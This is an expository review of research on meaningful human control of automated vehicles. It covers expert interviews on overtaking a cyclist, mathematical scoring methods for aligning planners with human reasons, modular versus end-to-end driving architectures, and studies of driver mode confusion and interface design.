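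Earlier language systems had an easier task. Wang and colleagues describe one called Talk2Drive, which used GPT-4 to interpret commands and reduced how often drivers took over, but only at simplified junctions and in car parks with few other road users. A language model can also express agreement with a reason that has no effect on its driving. *CARE-Drive* tests whether reasons affect a model's decisions by adding human reasons to its instructions for the cyclist scenario and examining how they influence what it does.

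### Interviews with experts

All of these methods learn from the person in the car. People outside have few ways to tell a car what they want, apart from the signals of police and road workers, so designers have to consult them, or someone who can speak for them, beforehand. The second chapter of Suryana's dissertation describes in full the interviews in which 18 experts judged the cyclist scenario.

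Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 people, chosen for their work on automated vehicles or recommended by earlier participants. Of the 18 who agreed, 12 worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. In video interviews planned to last 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewer read out a questionnaire and avoided commenting on the answers.

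In the first part, the researchers asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects matter and how they might affect the plan. They divided the answers into statements and separated what the car should do from the reason for doing it. They assigned each reason to one or more of four levels, Michon's three plus a normative level they added for morals, law and social expectations. They then grouped similar reasons into 13 categories.

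| Reason | Example of what experts wanted from the car | Levels of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leave extra room when something blocks the view | All four |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and behave like a predictable "good driver" | Normative, tactical, operational |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Interaction management | Predict pedestrians' movements and signal its own | Normative, strategic, tactical |
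| Cultural adaptation | Give way according to local custom | Normative, strategic, tactical |
| Social appropriateness | Drive courteously and avoid threatening moves | Normative, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing to save fuel | Normative, strategic |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers remain willing to use it | Strategic, tactical |
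| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings at all times | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before a handover | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver staying alert | Operational |

Environmental impact and the last three categories in the table have little support, because each came from a single expert. However, the final four interviews added no new categories, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would not have added many.

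One expert's example shows that a general principle like "do no harm" can leave open how road users should behave. The principle might seem to require a cyclist to stop whenever a pedestrian might step out, but Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless the pedestrian clearly commits to crossing. In California, the expert said, people might consider doing so improper or even immoral.

The researchers also had trouble agreeing on which level a reason belonged to. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones in the comparisons that Suryana gives as examples. For strategic reasons it was only 0.11 to 0.22, and for operational reasons 0.00 to 0.18. The coders settled their differences by discussion. If people with full transcripts disagree this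 much, software that has only pedal movements as data is unlikely to sort reasons into levels reliably.

### How the experts judged the cyclist case

The experts next watched a video of the cyclist scenario. Suryana's team asked them what the people and vehicles involved would do and why. Some experts also said what the car *should* do, which often differed from what they predicted it would do.

Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited traffic law and safety. Five described the driver taking over and passing, often to arrive on time. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind. Several said that it should pass despite the lines, because waiting could hold up traffic, frustrate people and stress a cyclist with a car close behind. Some took safety to mean avoiding a risky manoeuvre and others took it to mean avoiding the disruption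 caused by a very slow car, so an instruction to "put safety first" would not have settled whether the car should pass.

Finally, the experts ranked the intentions of three people. One of the 18 declined, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter.

| Person and intention | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, who wants a safe distance | 12 | 5 | 0 |
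| Road policymaker, who wants everyone to keep to their lanes for safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger, who wants to reach the office on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The experts who put the cyclist first pointed to the cyclist's vulnerability. Those who put the policymaker first stressed predictable rules and the public interest. Nobody put the passenger first, because the car protects the passenger and being late matters less than being hurt.

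The result is clear, but the question partly determined it. The cyclist and policymaker both wanted safety, while the passenger wanted to be punctual. The ranking may show only that experts value safety above punctuality, regardless of who wants each. A passenger on the way to hospital might have ranked higher. The experts were also speaking on behalf of cyclists, and Suryana acknowledges that the experts' views are mainly Western.

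Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes before the interests of better-protected people.
2. The car obeys the law by default, but may depart from it in a carefully limited way if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, and if it can fully maintain safety.
3. Any departure must serve the public good and not only the occupants' convenience.

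Under these guidelines, the passenger's meeting cannot justify crossing the lines. The cyclist's discomfort or a growing queue behind might justify it if the opposite lane is clear. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules would keep the car in its lane in either case.

Suryana's guidelines are closer to how a considerate driver might think, but they are harder to apply. The car would have to determine that passing is fully safe on a road where no safe passing zone is in sight. Manufacturers would also need legal permission, and Suryana suggests that policymakers consider allowing this flexibility within regulated limits.

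### Whose wishes should a speed setting follow?

Drivers can already choose how assertive some cars are. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, lists five speed profiles for a system the driver must supervise. Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible. Standard adjusts to the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still. Tesla introduced Sloth in October 2025 and brought back Mad Max shortly afterwards, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

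The profiles record what a driver wants but not why. If a driver selects Hurry for an important meeting, it will still be selected on the next trip because the car saves the choice. The profile descriptions also cover only speed and lanes, so no profile lets a driver choose both a quick arrival and extra room for cyclists.

Tesla has also made one form of control less precise. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, which reproduces Tesla's release notes, the scroll wheel now changes the profile, where it used to set an exact amount above or below a reference speed. The driver is responsible for the car's speed at all times, according to the same notes. The driver can still brake, but has the same responsibility as before with less precise control.

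There is a good case for personal settings because people differ. Schwager and colleagues cite an earlier finding that drivers who intervened more often by choice were less satisfied. Ignoring a driver's wishes may not make the car safer either. One of Suryana's experts warned that discomfort leads people to override the automation, and the five who described a takeover behind the cyclist expected this to happen. An impatient person would then drive the riskiest part of the trip manually.

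The case for fixed limits is that other people bear much of the risk. A pedestrian does not choose the profile of an approaching car and usually cannot see which one is in use. Manufacturers have also offered settings that break the law. InsideEVs reports that two of the three profiles in an earlier Tesla version, Average and Assertive, let the car roll through stops illegally. Suryana's third guideline would forbid this if the only benefit were a quicker trip for the occupants.

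The two cases are compatible if drivers choose within limits that they cannot change. Drivers could decide how briskly to accelerate on an empty road or which lane to prefer, while regulators set the minimum distance from a cyclist and decide when, if ever, a car may exceed the speed limit. Tesla's profiles do not divide the choices this way, since only Sloth's description mentions the speed limit. The posted limit may not always be the right boundary, and one of Suryana's experts argued that matching realistic traffic speeds can be safer than keeping strictly to it. But that argument is about everyone's safety, so whether a car may exceed the limit should not depend on whether one driver is in a hurry.

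The range of choices can already vary between markets. When The Driven tried the system in Australia in June 2026, the menu ran from Sloth to Hurry, without Mad Max. Deciding where the menu should end would require asking cyclists and pedestrians, but Suryana's interviews were with experts.

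## Turning human wishes into vehicle behaviour

Once a design team knows what the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker want, engineers must turn those wishes into something software can calculate with, such as a distance, a penalty or a limit. The calculation must then affect the steering and braking, usually through several further stages of software.

### Where a reason can enter and where it can get lost

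*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Sensors collect data, and the car works out its position on a map. A perception module detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable road, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their movements, a planning module chooses a path, and a controller steers and accelerates to follow it. Modules pass each other simplified summaries, such as a box around each object or a line for its expected path, so the next module has no access to anything a summary leaves out.

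The following table applies this to the cyclist.

| Stage | What it works out | How a reason can enter | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where the cyclist and the lane lines are | Training penalises a missed cyclist more than a false alarm | The car misses the cyclist or takes a solid line for a dashed one |
| Prediction | Where the cyclist will be in a few seconds | The forecast allows for a sudden swerve | The forecast is a straight line that leaves out the swaying |
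| Planning | Which path and speed to choose | Engineers put a cost on crossing the line or passing closely | The reason has no cost, or other costs outweigh it |
| Control | How to steer and accelerate along the path | Engineers limit how hard the car may brake or turn | The car keeps braking and speeding up behind the cyclist, although the plan was smooth |

Suryana concludes that tracking has to operate at every stage, from perception to control. The three methods that Delft researchers have developed in most detail all focus on planning, where reasons are easiest to write as formulas.

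### A car that learns to overtake

The first of them dates from 2020. Calvert and Mecacci wanted to show that meaningful human control could be a quantity that a car tries to increase, so they defined it as a sum:

control = tracking + tracing.

Tracking is the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score S represents the wish to avoid an accident or a feeling of danger, and the quickness score Q represents the driver's wish for a short trip. With the paper's constants put in, they are

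S = [log(g/v) + log(m/v)] / 5, cut off at 0 and 1,

Q = 0.8 · f(T) + 0.2 · (v₀ − |v − v₀|)/v₀.

Here g is the gap between car and cyclist in metres, m is the gap between car and centre line, v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed the driver wants. T is the time needed to get past the cyclist, and f(T) shrinks as T grows. Because of the logarithm, a change of a few centimetres matters much more when a gap is small than when it is large.

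Tracing is the product of knowledge K and capacity C:

K = 0.4 + 0.6 · (1 − 1/kʰ),

C = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − 2n/k),

where k is the number of times the car has met a cyclist, h sets how fast it learns, and n is the number of those meetings that went badly. The car overtakes as soon as

2 · K · C · S > Q.

A car has K = 0.4 and C = 1 on its first encounter. If Q is 0.6, it passes only when S exceeds 0.75. At the same Q, a car with long experience and a clean record has K close to 1 and passes when S exceeds 0.3. Waiting lowers Q, so both cars accept lower safety scores the longer they wait. At Q = 0.3, the experienced car needs a safety score of 0.15. The model sets no minimum safety score that holds regardless of impatience.

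Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters of up to 60 seconds each. If the cyclist swayed into the car's path during a pass and the gap shrank to zero, the program recorded a "bad experience" and made the car leave 1 centimetre more room in future. Bad experiences became rarer, the car needed less time to pass, and the total score rose. On a real road, each bad experience would be a collision unless the car swerved or braked, so a manufacturer could only let a car learn this way in simulation.

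The program also can't have used the safety formula exactly as written. The gaps g and m share a space about 1.2 metres wide and the car drives at 12 metres per second, so both logarithms would be negative, S would stay at 0 and the car would never overtake. The car did overtake, so the program must have scaled the quantities differently.

A deeper problem is that the tracing half of the sum no longer measures tracing, because K rises with the car's own experience, while the tracing condition concerns a person who understands the car. Calvert and Mecacci also assumed that drivers or designers knew they were responsible, and left this awareness out of the measure. Adding tracking to tracing lets a high score on one make up for a zero on the other, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both are necessary. Calvert and Mecacci multiplied knowledge by capacity because either is useless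 without the other, and the same argument would apply to tracking and tracing. They call the sum, the equal weights and many of their other choices arbitrary, and invite others to propose better ones.

### Checking an existing planner

Suryana and colleagues keep the car's ordinary planner and controller and add a supervisory layer, a program that checks whether the result still suits the people concerned.

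1. The planner joins short precomputed manoeuvres into a path. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the path with the lowest cost, where cost = w₁ · length + w₂ · roughness + w₃ · closeness to obstacles + w₄ · use of prohibited areas. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term matters.
2. The controller follows this path by repeatedly working out the best steering and acceleration for the next short stretch.
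3. At every time step, the supervisor gives the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver a score from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied).
4. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path. Normally w₄ is so large that the opposite lane is as good as a wall. For the new search the program can lower it, which opens that lane.

The scores use four formulas. D is the distance between the car and the cyclist in metres, and x is how many metres the car is over the centre line. t is the total number of seconds the car spends within 8 metres of the cyclist, and u is the total within 12 metres.

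| Score | Equals 1 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side | e^(−0.2x) |
| Cyclist's safety | D is more than 8 | e^(−0.2(8 − D)) |
| Cyclist's comfort | t is less than 5, or D is more than 8 | e^(−0.2(t − 5)) |
| Driver | u is less than 10, or D is more than 12 | e^(−0.2(u − 10)) |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. (The 2025 paper and Suryana's dissertation print the exponent for the cyclist's safety with the opposite sign, which would make the score rise above 1 as the car came closer. The later scoring paper has it right.)

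In simulation, the car without a supervisor followed the cyclist to the end, alternately braking and accelerating, and took 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1 while the driver's fell to 0. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path through the opposite lane, and the car passed the cyclist, returned to its lane and finished in 18 seconds. All the scores dipped during the pass and returned to 1 afterwards.

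The method is easy to add to an existing car, and it leaves a record of whose score prompted the change. Here the record shows that the driver's impatience triggered an illegal manoeuvre, which is questionable because Suryana's own guidelines forbid breaking a rule merely for the occupants' convenience. The pass may also have spared the cyclist some discomfort, but the program did not check for that before it opened the lane. Suryana acknowledges that the supervisor signals a conflict but does not resolve it. The supervisor also does not judge whether a driver could see far enough ahead to pass on a hilly road.

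The formulas have some odd consequences. The policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line, so a car could drive with most of its width on the wrong side without triggering a response. The cyclist's safety score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, a distance no car can keep while overtaking on a narrow two-lane road. Suryana and colleagues' formal statement of the problem requires every score to stay above its threshold at all times, which would rule out overtaking, so the working version has to tolerate low scores during the pass.

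The constant 0.2 appears in all four formulas, in some per metre and in others per second. Beyond the tolerated limits, each extra second of waiting therefore lowers the driver's score by about 18%, and each metre less distance lowers the cyclist's score by the same proportion. This exchange rate looks like a by-product of using the same constant everywhere, though it might be defensible. The researchers took the distances and times from studies of cyclists and drivers. They cite two reasons for the exponential shape: its simplicity, and a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about how people weigh probabilities, which is only loosely connected to metres of clearance.

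### Scoring candidate paths

The supervisor notices that a plan is bad but has no way to compare the alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, added this second step. When a score drops below 0.7, the planner generates several candidate trajectories, meaning paths with a position and speed for each moment, and the program ranks them:

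1. For each person i and each of that person's reasons b, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 at every time step, using the formulas above.
2. It averages these over the whole trajectory. Call the result F_ib.
3. It combines one person's reasons into Sᵢ = Σ α_ib · F_ib. The weights α_ib express how much each reason matters to that person and add up to 1.
4. It combines the people into Σ wᵢ · Sᵢ. The weights wᵢ express how much each person counts and also add up to 1.
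5. It multiplies the result by a balance term B, which is 1 when the weights match an ideal distribution and 0 when anybody's weight is 0.

With n people and ideal weights wᵢ* (normally 1/n each), the balance term is

B = (1 − √[(1/n) Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²] / √[Σ(wᵢ*)²]) · min(wᵢ/wᵢ*).

The first factor shrinks as the weights move away from the ideal, and the second is the most neglected person's weight as a fraction of their ideal weight. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Suryana and colleagues report B as 0.487, but their formula gives 0.404.

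The test case was a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic. Each of the three people had one reason. The candidate manoeuvres were passing with a small gap, passing with a medium gap, passing with a large gap that took the car far into the opposite lane, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass ranked first and staying behind last. The large-gap pass ranked first when the cyclist was given enough weight, and staying behind ranked first when the policymaker was.

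The next table shows how this happens. The personal scores are invented for illustration, but they reproduce those results. The last three columns give the weighted sums before multiplication by B.

| Candidate | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 0.6, others 0.2 | Policymaker 0.9, others 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
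| Medium gap | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Large gap | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

If the policymaker and driver share the remaining weight equally, the small gap wins when the cyclist's weight is 0.42 and the large gap wins when it is 0.44. Suryana and colleagues found the same kind of sudden switch. This sensitivity makes the weights hard to set, because the evidence about people's priorities is much less precise. Most of the experts in Suryana's interviews ranked the cyclist first, but an engineer cannot work out from a ranking whether to enter 0.42 or 0.44.

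The balance term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every candidate's total by the same number and can't change which one wins. A team that gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01 would get low totals for every candidate but make the same choice as without the term. The team could take the low totals as a warning about its weights, but the term would not protect the cyclist from them. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a team wanting strict obedience to the law may sometimes have to adjust the balance term as well as the weights, but under their formula, adjusting the term would not change the choice.

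The tightest pass scored highest under equal weights, which is troubling. Averaging over time probably contributes to this, because it dilutes brief dangers. Suppose a manoeuvre lasts 18 seconds and the car spends one of them half a metre from the cyclist. The formula gives about 0.22 for that second. If the score is 1 the rest of the time, the average is still 0.96. Suryana's dissertation allows for other ways of combining the moments, and an obvious one to try is using the worst moment's score instead of the average.

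The formulas would also favour dropping back and following the cyclist from 13 metres away, which was not among the candidate trajectories. With the supervisor's distances, the policymaker, cyclist and driver would all score 1, and no other trajectory could beat that under any weights. Yet the car would still be travelling at 5 km/h, and the driver would be just as late. This happens because the driver's formula measures time spent close behind a cyclist, which usually accompanies delay but doesn't measure it directly. Comparing the expected arrival time with that of an unobstructed trip would be closer to what the driver wants.

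The method's main advantage is that it is explicit, which makes these faults visible. An engineer can check whether the car's choices match the team's intended priorities. An investigator can work backwards from a choice to the range of weights that could have produced it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use the method when approving a vehicle type, without needing the manufacturer's source code.

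### The safety buffer and its price

A car's formulas will never match people's reasons exactly. Calvert and colleagues therefore advise designers to add a safety buffer, b:

car's reasons → human reasons + b.

The arrow means that designers should bring the reasons encoded in the car as close as possible to human reasons, then add a buffer for any remaining mismatch. The expression is more a design principle than an equation because b has no fixed unit. As examples of buffers, Calvert and colleagues give extra time for handing control to the driver and a request that the driver or passenger confirm a manoeuvre. The additional centimetre that the 2020 model leaves after each bad experience is a similar buffer.

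Buffers have drawbacks, which often fall on someone other than the person they protect. If the car moves from 1 metre over the centre line to 1.5 metres to give the cyclist another half metre, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.74, and on a real road any oncoming driver loses the same half metre. A request for confirmation takes time, and the gap in traffic may close before the person answers. If requests come often, people may approve them by reflex.

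Designers also need to know which direction is safe before they add a buffer. More distance from a cyclist is nearly always safer for the cyclist. The wait before passing has no equally safe direction, because a longer wait frustrates the driver and may stress the cyclist, while a shorter one makes a hasty pass more likely. When reasons conflict like this, adding a margin for one person's benefit means deciding whose reasons take priority, and somebody should make that decision openly.

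### What the three methods take for granted

All three methods assume that the car's perception is correct. The supervisor takes D from the perception module without checking it. If the cameras miss the cyclist altogether, no short distance lowers the cyclist's score, so the supervisor does not intervene. The fatal 2016 crash with the truck was a failure of this sort, and none of these formulas would have prevented it. They would be safer if uncertainty about an object lowered the scores, but the car would then brake or replan for many things that turn out to be shadows.

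The reasons are also fixed in advance. Every cyclist is assumed to tolerate exactly 5 seconds of close following, and every driver exactly 10. The scores stay the same even if a cyclist waves the car past or the driver is in no hurry. The car's behaviour therefore varies with what engineers believe people usually want, which is a weaker form of tracking than responding to the people present. Methods for learning individual wishes could supply better numbers for the driver, but the car usually has no earlier data on the cyclist.

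The team also has to choose which people to include. Suryana and colleagues say that their framework can include any number, and mathematically it can. But if seven drivers are queuing behind the car and the team adds them all with equal weights, the cyclist's weight falls from a third to a tenth, and the result favours whatever gets the queue moving. Treating the queue as one person avoids this but gives seven drivers no more weight than one. The formulas work either way, so the team has to decide on other grounds.

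Finally, the evidence comes from simulations with one car and one cyclist. Suryana and colleagues list dense traffic, negotiation among several road users and long-term planning as future work. They also doubt whether people would recognise their own reasons in the formulas. A police officer, for example, may regard any crossing of a solid line as illegal, however small.

### When each subsystem succeeds and the car fails

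Engineers usually train and test each learned module against its own objective. A detector might have to label a certain share of objects correctly, and a predictor might have to keep its average error small. Calvert and colleagues point out that these objectives are narrow and technical, while people's reasons concern what the whole car does. They discuss cars that failed to recognise a crossing truck or an approaching tunnel. The labels these systems produced may have been reasonable given their training and the distorted input. The systems had met their objectives, but their labels were no longer connected to the wish to avoid a crash.

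The same could happen behind the cyclist without any obvious error. Suppose the detector finds 99% of cyclists and the predictor's forecasts are off by 30 centimetres on average, both within their specifications. The predictor achieves its low average by forecasting a straight path through the middle of the cyclist's swaying. The planner leaves the required clearance from that path, and the controller follows the plan to within a few centimetres. No module's specification requires room for the swaying, so all four pass their tests even though the car brushes past a cyclist who happens to sway outwards.

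Calvert and colleagues propose two remedies. Designers can build human reasons into each module's objective, or at least choose objectives that correlate with those reasons. They can also connect the modules so that the reasons are preserved through the whole chain, and build in a check against a basic set of human reasons. For the predictor, the first remedy could mean penalising forecasts that underestimate how far a cyclist might move towards the car. This would increase the predictor's average error, so the prediction team would need permission to miss its old target.

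### Replacing the modules with one network

Many developers are moving towards end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data into a path or into steering and acceleration. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the purest version, in which a single learned module replaces all the separate ones. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* presents a version in which perception, mapping, prediction and planning remain as connected parts, but engineers train them together using backpropagation, which traces an error in the output back through the network and adjusts everything that contributed to it.

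Training perception, prediction and planning together addresses the problem of separate objectives. If the car passes a swaying cyclist too closely in training, the correction can reach the parts that perceive and predict as well as the part that plans. The network can learn to pass on information about swaying because the final result depends on it, even if no engineer thought to include it in a summary. There are also fewer interfaces between modules where a reason could be lost.

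But joint training only passes on reasons that the final objective includes. If the objective is to imitate recorded drivers, the error signal will also reinforce their lapses. A modular car with an incomplete list of penalties has the same problem, although people can read that list.

End-to-end driving also gives engineers fewer places to intervene. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* says modular designs are easier to debug, allow targeted improvements and have parts that engineers can replace independently. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* describes the lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for end-to-end learning. The supervisory layer changes the car's behaviour by lowering w₄, the penalty for using prohibited areas, but a network that learned to drive from examples may have no such number. Its tendency to avoid crossing a solid line is spread over many learned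 connections, which also affect other behaviour. To change that tendency, engineers would probably have to retrain the network and then test whether anything else had changed.

Suryana and colleagues state that trajectory scoring works with both end-to-end and modular planners, without major changes to the car's core. This holds if the network outputs several candidate trajectories. If it outputs only one, the program can score it but has nothing to compare it with. If it outputs only steering and acceleration, an extra step must first calculate the resulting trajectory. The formulas also need the positions of the cyclist and the centre line. An end-to-end network does not necessarily output these, in which case the scoring would need its own perception module.

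Checking the driving network with a separate module brings back one of the boundaries between modules that end-to-end training removed, but if the two have separate perception, one may notice a cyclist that the other missed. If they rely on the same perception, both will miss the same cyclist. Separate perception requires more hardware and computation, and designers must also decide what the car should do when the two disagree about whether a cyclist is there.

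## Showing people what the system is doing and what it cannot do

If a car's two perception modules disagree about whether a cyclist is ahead, the driver can often settle it by looking, but only if the driver knows about the disagreement. Tracing requires someone who understands what the system can do. A driver's understanding has to keep up as those abilities change with the road, the light and the mode. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports a workshop at which 11 experts from industry, government and research agreed that drivers often don't know what their cars can do, and sometimes don't know which mode is active.

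### Seven kinds of status

An instruction to "show the system's status" can refer to at least seven kinds of information. The car cannot determine some of them, so no display can show them.

| Kind of status | Example behind a cyclist | What the car can determine | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Cruise control and lane keeping are both on | The mode, because its own software sets it | Whether the driver has understood it |
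| Responsibility | The driver must supervise | The rule that goes with the mode | Whether the driver accepts that rule |
| Perception | There is a cyclist 12 metres ahead | What it has detected | What it has missed |
| Next action | The car will stay behind | Its current plan | What the cyclist will do to upset the plan |
| Confidence | The object is 90% likely to be a cyclist | An estimate | Whether the estimate holds in unfamiliar conditions |
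| Edge of the operational design domain | The lane markings end in 200 metres | Limits that are on its map or that a sensor can measure | All other limits |
| Failure | Dirt is blocking a camera | Broken connections and many blocked or misaligned sensors | Faults that produce believable data |

The perception row contains the hardest problem. A perception system cannot report that it has missed a cyclist, because it would have to detect the cyclist to do so. In the fatal 2016 crash, a display of detected objects would not have shown the truck. Engineers can look for indirect signs of a miss, such as conflicting readings from two sensors, a lane line that is on the map but that the camera doesn't detect, or an object that suddenly disappears. These signs reveal some misses, but not those shared by all the sensors.

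The edge of the operational design domain causes a similar problem. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for level 2 assistance, defines a system as active when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. An "active" light therefore shows the software's assessment, which can be wrong. The manufacturer must list any boundary that the system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that this limitation does not make the system unsafe. The manual may describe such a boundary, but the system cannot warn the driver when the car crosses it.

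Drivers can also easily confuse the system's mode with who is responsible, because designers often use one symbol for both. A green steering wheel symbol shows that the car is steering, but at level 2 the driver is responsible and must watch the road whether the symbol is green or grey.

### Mode confusion on a public road

Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which automation mode is active or who is responsible for driving. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied it in Gothenburg with 16 car commuters who were used to adaptive cruise control. Each drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a highway at speeds of up to 80 km/h. They could drive manually, use level 2 assistance or, on certain stretches, use level 3 automation. A second driver, hidden in the back seat with separate controls, simulated the level 3 automation.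 Before the drive, the researchers explained both systems much as a dealer might when handing over a new car.

| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at level 3 | 12 | 3 |
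| Did not know the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

(For the attempts to switch on level 3, the paper's table gives 15 drivers but its text gives four.)

Some of the errors came from controls with side effects. Touching the brake or holding down the accelerator cancelled level 2, and the drivers who did this saw that the assistance had turned off but couldn't work out why. One of them guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to". The software had registered the pedal input, but the display did not show that this was the cause.

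Other errors came from the rules for changing modes. When level 3 ended, the car always went to manual driving. Two of the three drivers who were confused at that point had expected it to return to level 2, which they had used before. All three cases happened at a driver's first takeover request, so people seem to learn this rule quickly. But at that first request, a driver who wrongly believes that level 2 is on may not be steering.

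Drivers also brought expectations with them. *Mind over Matter*, which describes a study with the same design and number of participants, found that drivers made errors with both displays and concluded that preconceptions contributed heavily to them. Kim and colleagues reach a similar view, although 16 of the 19 attempts to switch on level 3 happened with one display and three with the other. They found nothing in the displays or interviews to explain the gap and attributed the attempts to trial and error. That may be right, but a difference this large should be tested in a separate experiment.

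The counts don't show how often owners get confused, since the sample was small and everyone was new to the car. They also combine different kinds of behaviour. Holding the wheel at level 3 is allowed and harmless, and one of the drivers who did it said they were trying to work out the difference between the two systems. A driver who lets go at level 2 may be confused, or may know the rule and want to test the car, as two of the 11 cases suggest. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* draws attention to this habit of inferring what drivers understand from whether their behaviour suits the mode. Asking them is more direct. *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* (Hentati and Moldovan, 2026) lists a "mode confusion rate", the percentage of events in which the driver names the wrong mode.

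Some drivers don't know which modes their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that a published catalogue listed as having adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% believed their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. Owners who were both right and confident tended to mention having used the feature, received clear feedback in the car, or heard an explanation from the dealer. Because every car had both features, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature that isn't there.

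### Principles for the interface

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, give the most widely used principles for interface design. An interface should help the driver understand the car's abilities and status, trust it as much as it deserves, and pay the right amount of attention. It should also prevent surprises, provide comfort and be easy to use. They count everything that passes information between car and driver as part of the interface, including the feel of the pedals and the way the car moves.

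To prevent surprises and keep trust at the right level, they ask for four qualities:

- *Observability.* The driver can find out which mode is active and whether the car is receiving the information it needs.
- *Predictability.* The driver can tell in advance whether the car will cope. This is difficult when the limits are irregular. A car may take a curve well behind a slower vehicle and then fail in the same curve at a higher speed with nobody in front.
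- *Directability.* Driver and car can each influence what the other does.
- *Timeliness.* Information arrives early enough to act on, which means earlier for someone who has not been watching the road.

Carsten and Martens found that cars on sale at the time often failed to show drivers clearly what the system was doing. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering wheel symbol turned from green to grey when lane keeping was switched on but not working properly. Some cars sounded no alert when the system stopped steering, or sounded one only if the driver's hands were off the wheel. A driver who was watching the road, as level 2 requires, would notice the grey symbol only by chance, so the first noticeable sign might be the car drifting out of its lane.

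Their main remedy is to let drivers switch on a feature only where it works well, which leaves drivers fewer limits to remember and reduces the need for a display. The Gothenburg study shows that this is not enough. The level 3 feature was available only under suitable conditions, which prevented unsafe use, but drivers kept pressing the buttons elsewhere because nothing explained why the feature was unavailable. A short message such as "available after the next junction" would have given them an explanation.

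Principles like these are hard to test. Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan, in *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility*, object that a guideline asking for "timely" communication gives an engineer no threshold. They cite a better version, which requires the car to signal that lane keeping has gone into stand-by within 0.5 seconds of losing the lane markings. An inspector can measure compliance with that limit, which equals about 14 metres of travel at 100 km/h. But the limit doesn't help when the camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, because the software doesn't register that it has lost the markings.

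### Sight, sound and touch

| Channel | What it conveys well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Lasting states, and several details at once | The driver has to look, and may miss a small change |
| Sound | That something has just changed, wherever the driver is looking | It ends, it carries little detail, and frequent sounds annoy people |
| Haptic: vibration or force in the wheel, pedals or seat | Urgency, and sometimes a direction, close to the control that the driver should use | It needs contact, so a vibrating wheel doesn't reach a driver who has let go |
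| The car's own movement | That the car is braking, speeding up or drifting | It often comes after the moment when a warning would have helped |

Drivers rely on the car's movement to tell what the system is doing. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study in which drivers often noticed a change in the car's speed, rather than the display, when cruise control switched on or off. In one case they missed an unintended deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual signal.

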